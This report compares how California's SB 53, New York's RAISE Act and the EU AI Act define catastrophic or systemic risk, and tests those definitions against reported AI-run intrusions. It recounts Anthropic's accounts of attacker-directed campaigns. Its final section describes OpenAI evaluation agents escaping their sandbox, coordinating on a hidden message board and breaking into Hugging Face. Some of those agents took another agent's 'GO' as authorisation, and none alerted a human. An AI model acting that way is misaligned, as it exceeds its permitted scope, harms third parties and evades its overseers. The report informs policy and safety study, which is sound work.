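# Would documented AI-run cyber intrusions count as catastrophic under California, New York and EU rules?

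## What the three texts define and whom they cover

Since late 2025, AI developers have disclosed a series of computer intrusions in which AI agents did most or all of the work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. In some cases people chose the victims and left the agents to break in, while in others nobody had ordered an attack on the victim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's law on advanced AI, lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that went from hypothetical to documented in about a year.

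Over the same period, three jurisdictions adopted rules for the companies that build the most capable models. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state rewrote in March 2026. The European Union has the AI Act and a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it. Both state laws rest on the defined term "catastrophic risk", while the EU rules rest on a different one, "systemic risk".

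Suppose a developer announces that agents running on its model broke into the networks of several real companies and copied data. Nobody died, and the victims repaired their systems within weeks. Whether this counts as catastrophic under SB 53 depends on the law's definition, which is much narrower than its findings. The findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" alongside biological attacks and loss of control, so legislators certainly had hacking in mind, but findings only explain why a legislature acted.

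SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer must assess, publish and report. A large developer that fails in those duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not forbid catastrophic risk or make developers pay for harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

### The definition in SB 53

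AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the statute, contains the definition of catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. A risk must meet every element of the definition, but the harm and conduct elements can each be met in more than one way.

The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", but the statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Because the definition covers a risk, it can be met before anyone is harmed.

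The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. (Roughly, a frontier model is one trained with an enormous amount of computing, and a frontier developer is whoever trains it; the exact thresholds come further down.) These four terms cover models that outsiders rent, models that the company runs only on its own premises, and models still in training. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, but "development" and "use" probably still cover what happens when an outside firm tests a model. This matters because several of the disclosed intrusions began in tests.

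The statute also requires that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. The activity need not be the sole cause, since a human attacker and a model can both contribute materially to the same break-in. The statute does not specify how large the contribution must be.

The harm element is met by either the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, with deaths and injuries counted together, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. "Property" includes intangible property, which could include stolen data or trade secrets. Section 22757.16 separately excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a fall in a victim's share price does not count. Paraphrases tend to describe the property test imprecisely. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) uses the phrase "economic damages", which would naturally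 include lost sales and the wages of the people who clean up. The statute refers to property, and it is at least arguable whether those costs qualify.

All of that harm must arise "from a single incident", so harm from unrelated break-ins cannot be added together to reach the threshold. The statute does not define "incident", which leaves open whether a campaign against thirty victims is one incident or thirty.

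Finally the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

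In the middle item, the phrase about human oversight applies to everything listed, including cyberattacks. A cyberattack that a person closely supervises is therefore outside the item, however much damage it does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the American bills as covering serious crimes with minimal human control "and cyberattacks". This wording suggests that cyberattacks count with or without a human in charge, which is not true of SB 53. The third item requires only evasion of control and the harm element common to all three items, so it can be met without a crime or a cyberattack. The statute does not define "cyberattack" or "evading the control", and it sets no test for when oversight is meaningful.

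The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that a model outputs, if that information is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). This exclusion fits a chatbot that repeats a textbook better than an agent that breaks into a network, because the agent's danger lies mainly in what it does rather than what it tells anyone. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include an authorised military or intelligence operation. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because a risk without material contribution already fails the main definition, but it does make clear that a developer is not exempt merely because its model used ordinary hacking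 tools that somebody else wrote.

The definition reached this form late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes that the bill's author had made to meet opposition. He had folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", added exemptions, including the one for equity, and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Nearly all the changes made the bill easier on developers, but the casualty threshold fell. An earlier analysis by the committee had summarised it as more than 100 deaths.

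### New York's near-copy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She wrote in an accompanying memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 as aligning the act with California's. The official text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one whose definition of catastrophic risk, section 1420(3), matches SB 53's almost word for word. New York spells out "fifty" and "one billion dollars" where California uses figures. It also adds an "or" before the last kind of conduct, which doesn't change the meaning because both lists begin with "any of the following".

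New York and California both exclude lost equity value. New York's exclusion is in a separate section, 1423, which repeats California's section 22757.16. DWT's summary of the definition lists only the other three exclusions. On the wording alone, an intrusion that does not meet the definition in one state should not meet it in the other.

The surrounding text does differ in places, and a few of the differences could matter for an intrusion:

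- New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 has no matching clause.
- New York defines "person" so as to leave out government bodies, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research on AI models.
- New York's findings mention catastrophic risks but drop California's list of examples, hacking among them.
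- SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. New York left that sentence out.
- New York expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm.

The difference to watch between the New York and California laws is rulemaking power. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt any regulations needed to implement the act, and it could in principle use them to explain what a cyberattack is or when oversight is meaningful. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53, has no such general power; the statute lets it adopt regulations that accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. The two states could therefore come to interpret identical definitions differently.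 Until New York's office issues regulations, the statutory text is the only safe guide there, and even good law firms' summaries can be imprecise. Davis Polk, for instance, gives the property threshold as "at least 1 billion dollars", but the act requires more than 1 billion dollars.

### A risk and an event

In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "catastrophic" describes a risk. The events that a developer must report are called "critical safety incidents", and neither state law has a category called "catastrophic incident".

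Two hypothetical cases show the difference between a catastrophic risk and an intrusion. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model can shut down a chemical plant's control systems without human direction, and the company has weak protections against that use. There may well be a catastrophic risk even though no intrusion has taken place, because the definition requires only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Now suppose an agent breaks into a small retailer and copies its customer list. This is an intrusion, but the theft would not kill anyone or cause a billion dollars in damage. It would be relevant to catastrophic risk, if at all, as evidence that the same agent might have done far more harm if directed at a hospital or a power company.

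Each term carries different duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risk from models it uses internally. No frontier developer, large or small, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. These duties apply even if no incident occurs. The duty to report starts only when one of four kinds of critical safety incident has occurred. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery. New York requires it within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

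The two terms are connected, though. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and the definitions of the other two use the phrase "catastrophic risk." A company therefore has to report an intrusion that physically hurts nobody only if the intrusion involves a catastrophic risk as defined in section 22757.11(c) or its New York equivalent.

### The EU's act and its code

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that binds every provider within its scope ("provider" is the EU word for what the Americans call a developer), while the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says providers "can rely on" the code's safety and security chapter to comply with their obligations under the act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance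 in some other way. A company that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the act and show by its own means that it has done so.

Those duties are in Article 55(1) of the act. CSET lists four: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the models. The second and third matter most for an intrusion, and they raise separate questions. One is whether the model presents a systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The other is whether there has been a serious incident, meaning an event with one of several listed results, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

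The EU rules therefore distinguish risk from event as the American laws do, but they connect the two differently. The EU definition of a serious incident does not refer to systemic risk, so an event with one of the listed results is reportable whether or not it indicates a large-scale danger. In California, the reporting rule for an intrusion without physical injury depends on the catastrophic-risk definition, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The EU definition of systemic risk has no such figures, and CSIS finds that the European approach also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm.

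The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says it is relevant only for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". This limit matters for agents because an agent is usually a system, which is a model plus the software that lets it act. If a company builds an agent on another company's model and the agent goes wrong, the chapter's commitments still belong to the model's provider.

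### Which models and which companies

Both state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to reach that number. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

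DWT points out that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other people's models. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that attacks with a rented model is not one either, unless it has trained a frontier model itself. The duties fall on the company that made the model, even if that company detected the misuse.

Outsiders often can't know for certain whether a model is above the training-compute threshold. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins had to rely on outside analysts, who put only a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, with other major developers likely to follow soon. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations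 On Frontier AI Systems*, on a third state law with the same threshold, still put the number at "only a handful" in July 2026, with a projection of about 30 by 2027. The California Legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

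The uncertainty matters most for intrusions from 2025. A company may be a frontier developer because it has begun training a very large model, even though the intrusion involved an older, smaller one. The catastrophic-risk definition covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so it would not apply in that case, however much damage the intrusion caused.

California has one exception to this. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, in the Labor Code, has a second definition of catastrophic risk that is the same except that it refers to a "foundation model" throughout. An employee who works on safety at a frontier developer may therefore be protected when disclosing dangers from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident with that model. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

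The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), which judged in July 2025 that this covered all frontier models at the time. The European Commission can also designate smaller models because of their capabilities, as Third Way, an American think tank, notes. A model whose status under California law is unclear will usually fall well within the EU rules.

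### From when

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general; the Department of Financial Services for disclosure filings | European Commission, from 2 August 2026 |

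Federal law could still block the California and New York acts. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards these two acts as prime targets. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft bill that would freeze state regulation of AI development for three years. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the draft defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. California wants to go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026.

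Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was in effect in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on the 29th of that month, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that discovered an intrusion campaign in 2025 therefore could not have broken SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. The RAISE Act's reporting duty starts later still and has not yet begun, so it does not yet cover any intrusion from 2025 or 2026. Comparing either statute's definition with the facts of September 2025 can show which elements fit, but not that anybody violated the statute.

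EU law was only partly in force in September 2025. The provider had until August 2027 to comply if it had put the model on the market before 2 August 2025. The duties applied immediately to a newer model, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The rules apply more fully to intrusions in 2026, since SB 53 has covered any frontier model since January and the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August.

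## Campaigns directed by people and carried out largely by AI agents

The most detailed public account of an AI-run intrusion campaign in 2025 is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and published its account on 13 November. In this human-directed campaign, people chose the targets and AI agents carried out most of the work. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "Generative Threat Group").

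The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that most of the attempts failed, in written testimony for a December 2025 hearing published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Some press accounts confused attempts with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by reporting that, according to Anthropic, the group breached at least 30 organisations.

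Anthropic says the confirmed victims include major technology corporations and government agencies. It doesn't say whether the group got into any chemical manufacturers, the kind of target on the list where physical harm is easiest to imagine.

The attackers took user credentials, system configurations and what Anthropic calls sensitive operational data. At one technology company, they had the model search databases for proprietary information. Anthropic does not say how much data they took. It found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so the harm may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts.

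Anthropic has "high confidence" in the attribution. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers and that its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

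### Who decided what

Each campaign began when a person entered a target. The operators had already built a software framework that divided an attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude at once. The framework ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run code by itself. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing.

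The campaign had approval points, stages at which a person had to agree before the agents went on. Anthropic describes three of them:

- moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, which means using a weakness to get in;
- using stolen credentials to go further into the network;
- deciding which data to remove and keep.

Between those points, Claude mostly worked alone. It mapped the targets' systems without human guidance, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings for a person to review. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude waited for that review before starting the next step. In a separate, shorter post, Anthropic (2025) estimated that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points".

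Anthropic gives two examples of how the model and its human operator divided the work. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing to exploit it, breaking in and looking around, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review and approval. On those figures, people accounted for roughly 1 to 14 percent of the working time.

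In the first example, the operator approves before the model breaks in. In the second, approval is listed last, after the model has logged in with stolen credentials, created an account for getting back in later, and downloaded the results to a "local system". Anthropic does not explain whose system that was. If the list is chronological and the system belonged to the attackers, the operator was approving what to keep after the data had left the victim's network.

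Anthropic's account of the stolen credentials is also a little inconsistent. In its overview, people authorised the use of credentials to move through a network. In its detailed description of that phase, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which suggests that the model could enter other systems without approval. The difference bears on whether the approval points amounted to meaningful oversight.

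The report's best-known figure is that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, which Anthropic inferred from the number and speed of requests and from patterns of activity. It is not always clear what the percentage is a share of, since the full report refers to "tactical work", the shorter post to the campaign, and Graham's written testimony to campaign tasks. The estimate also seems to exclude building the framework, which Klein described as the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human work. Graham offered a different comparison, a ten-person team with one human manager.

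People also had to check Claude's output because the model often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The labels people have given the campaign are a poor guide to these facts. Anthropic's executive summary refers to "minimal human oversight", but a later heading in the same report describes autonomous operations "with human supervision". The shorter post describes an attack "without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". SB 53's definition uses the words oversight, intervention and supervision, so it is safer to compare the definition with what the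 operators did than with anyone's summary of their actions.

### What Anthropic left out, and the dispute over its evidence

Anthropic names Claude and Claude Code but not the model version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the campaign involved a frontier model as the state laws define one.

The report also gives no repair costs, no value for the stolen data and no account of interrupted services. It mentions no deaths, injuries or other physical harm, but this is weaker evidence than a finding that none occurred. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, but the victims, whom it does not name, were better placed to know what happened on their networks afterwards.

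The victims' locations are uncertain. In written testimony, Graham referred to foreign governments and global companies. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, described targets "across the United States". Neither account establishes whether any victim was in the European Union.

Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", which was security researchers' main complaint. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, also criticised the missing detail, but more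 mildly.

Others doubted Anthropic's motives. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

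Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to release them to the general public. Graham told Congress the same in December, and added in his written testimony that the recipients included other frontier AI developers. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic kept information from defenders, but it doesn't help outsiders check Anthropic's account, which is still the source of nearly everything publicly known about the campaign.

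The more important doubt for the legal definitions is how much the model did by itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know how often humans had to intervene, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools.

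Tentler's objection looks weaker now that Anthropic has described several more groups working in similar ways, though those accounts also rest largely on Anthropic's own evidence. Easterly's questions remain open because, although the timing examples show how two stages went, Anthropic has not published a log of human interventions or a count of approvals given and refused.

Anthropic did correct one error in the shorter post, which originally claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, a day after publication, the company changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The difference is large, and speed was one of Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that the model had worked autonomously. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so that conclusion probably still holds. But a high request rate alone shows only that software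 was sending the requests, and is little evidence of how closely anyone was watching.

### The extortion operation of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes an earlier case in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic, which tracks the criminal as GTG-2002, wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported this without the word "potentially".

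The criminal took social security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled documents. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also writes in the same report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid or what the victims spent on recovery, and it mentions no interruption to patient care or emergency services. Unlike most ransomware attackers, the criminal did not encrypt the victims' systems.

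Anthropic treats this as a case with more human direction than GTG-1002. In November it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop", directing the operation. Its August account is less clear about how much people directed, because it says the model made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the extortion demands. The model also analysed victims' finances to set the ransom.

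The attacker gave the model standing instructions, but Anthropic describes these as a guide to preferences. In an illustrative session summary that Anthropic simulated for the report, the user had "disabled confirmations", presumably the prompts that ask a person for approval before the tool acts. The attacker and the model also seem to have shared the choice of victims. The model scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weak ones, and the attacker picked opportunistically from the results.

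So the attacker may have been more involved from hour to hour than GTG-1002's operators were, but with fewer fixed approval points. Anthropic's two reports do not give enough detail to be sure.

### Later campaigns with more autonomy

Anthropic released a much longer account of misuse on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names the model families in the cyber cases (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) but not the versions, and reports no malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. For a broader study, it analysed 832 accounts it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

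Some of the new campaigns involved less human control than GTG-1002. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, ran an automated system in which agents, without human supervision, looked for weaknesses in live systems and tried to exploit them. Anthropic describes no human approval step between the two. In another campaign, the group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. People still chose the targets, and the group also used a second workflow that Anthropic labels "human-directed".

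GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of victims, and left it to work out the rest. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to extract the data of about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

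The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from another victim, a technology provider. They also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If true, this is the closest any of these cases comes to physical danger, but Anthropic does not report that they used the access.

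A hacktivist labelled GTG-50029 worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. They tracked 42 targets, broke into at least 14 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. One theft produced about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then published a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement, which exposed those people to harm.

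The degree of autonomy can vary within one espionage operation. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. A human made each targeting decision, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

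The other group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly fifty organisations. It ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule without human involvement, but these agents gathered openly accessible material. The operators were more directly involved in the intrusions, where they took student data and a government agency's citizen records.

Across all these cases, Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Evidence that humans did little in an intrusion therefore doesn't establish how many people were injured or how much was lost.

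Anthropic gives no measured losses for any of the victims. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, through extortion or sale, but this asking price doesn't measure the victim's loss. The report also mentions an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

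The evidence is somewhat better than it was in 2025. Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the groups, as its critics had wanted. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 used. Microsoft's report gives outside support for part of the GTG-20006 case, but not for Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI did.

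Other companies' disclosures from late 2025 describe a smaller role for AI, short of agents largely running a campaign by themselves. The Stack's summary of OpenAI's October 2025 report describes attackers using OpenAI's models for tasks such as writing basic malware prototypes. According to LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Google vice president Royal Hansen told Congress about malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running, but called the development "still nascent".

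### The facts that bear on the law

Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries in any of the campaigns below. "None given" means Anthropic published no figure for the victims' losses, though they may have suffered some.

| Campaign | Who chose the targets | Who approved the steps | What the attackers took | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | People | People approved exploitation, at least some use of stolen credentials, and final data removal | Credentials, system configurations, operational data | None given |
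| GTG-2002, 2025 | A person, apparently from the results of the model's scans | No fixed approval points described | Health, financial and identity records; export-controlled documents | None given; demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 |
| GTG-20006, 2025–26 | People, one target at a time | People directed intrusions; some scheduled jobs ran alone | More than 300,000 identity records; mail from at least eight organisations | None given |
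| GTG-50014, 2025–26 | People | People set general goals; agents did nearly all the work in one theft | Over a terabyte from one victim; data of about 200 customers of another | None given; ransom sought, amount not stated |
| GTG-10007, 2025–26 | People | No fixed approval points described | Student data; citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses | None given |
| GTG-50020, 2025–26 | People | No approval before exploitation in one automated system | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; access keys for AI services | None given; $1.5 million to $2.5 million sought |
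| GTG-50029, 2026 | One person | No fixed approval points described | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including donor, member and student records | None given |

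## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody had ordered against the victim

In each of the campaigns above, a person wanted to get into someone else's network. In July 2026, by contrast, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an agent-initiated intrusion, meaning that an AI agent broke into a real system that no person had ordered it to attack.

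The public evidence on the Hugging Face incident is much better than that on the campaigns Anthropic described, because the victim (Hugging Face), the developer (OpenAI) and outside investigators have all published accounts. The first was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, and on 26 August it released a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

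The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The questions did not cover the extent of the security compromise, so the investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved but not about what Hugging Face lost.

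### The test the agents were taking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a target program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. So the agents had been told to attack something, but it was a practice target that OpenAI had set up. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent could use only the specified weakness and would fail if it got the flag some other way.

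ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. It also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many of its training runs, but not during these evaluations.

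About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI first called the internal model "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary gives no training-compute figure for either.

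### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Starting on 8 July, they got around both restrictions and left their test environment by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

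On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent quickly joined in. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

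OpenAI's summary refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents sometimes asked each other for permission. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, a person approved the break-ins.

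Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that had proposed the plan complied. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. The researchers also searched the transcripts, OpenAI's records of each agent's reasoning and actions, for any attempt to alert a human. Between three and six agents had considered alerting someone, but none had tried.

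### What people knew, and when

The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

- **Late May:** An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
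- **4–5 July:** Agents overloaded the same internal service and it went down. Responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
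- **19 July:** An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' involvement.

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

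Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. It says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on 27 June, more than a week before the evaluations resumed.

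The early warnings did not point to an attack on Hugging Face in particular. On 26 May, however, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed user credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

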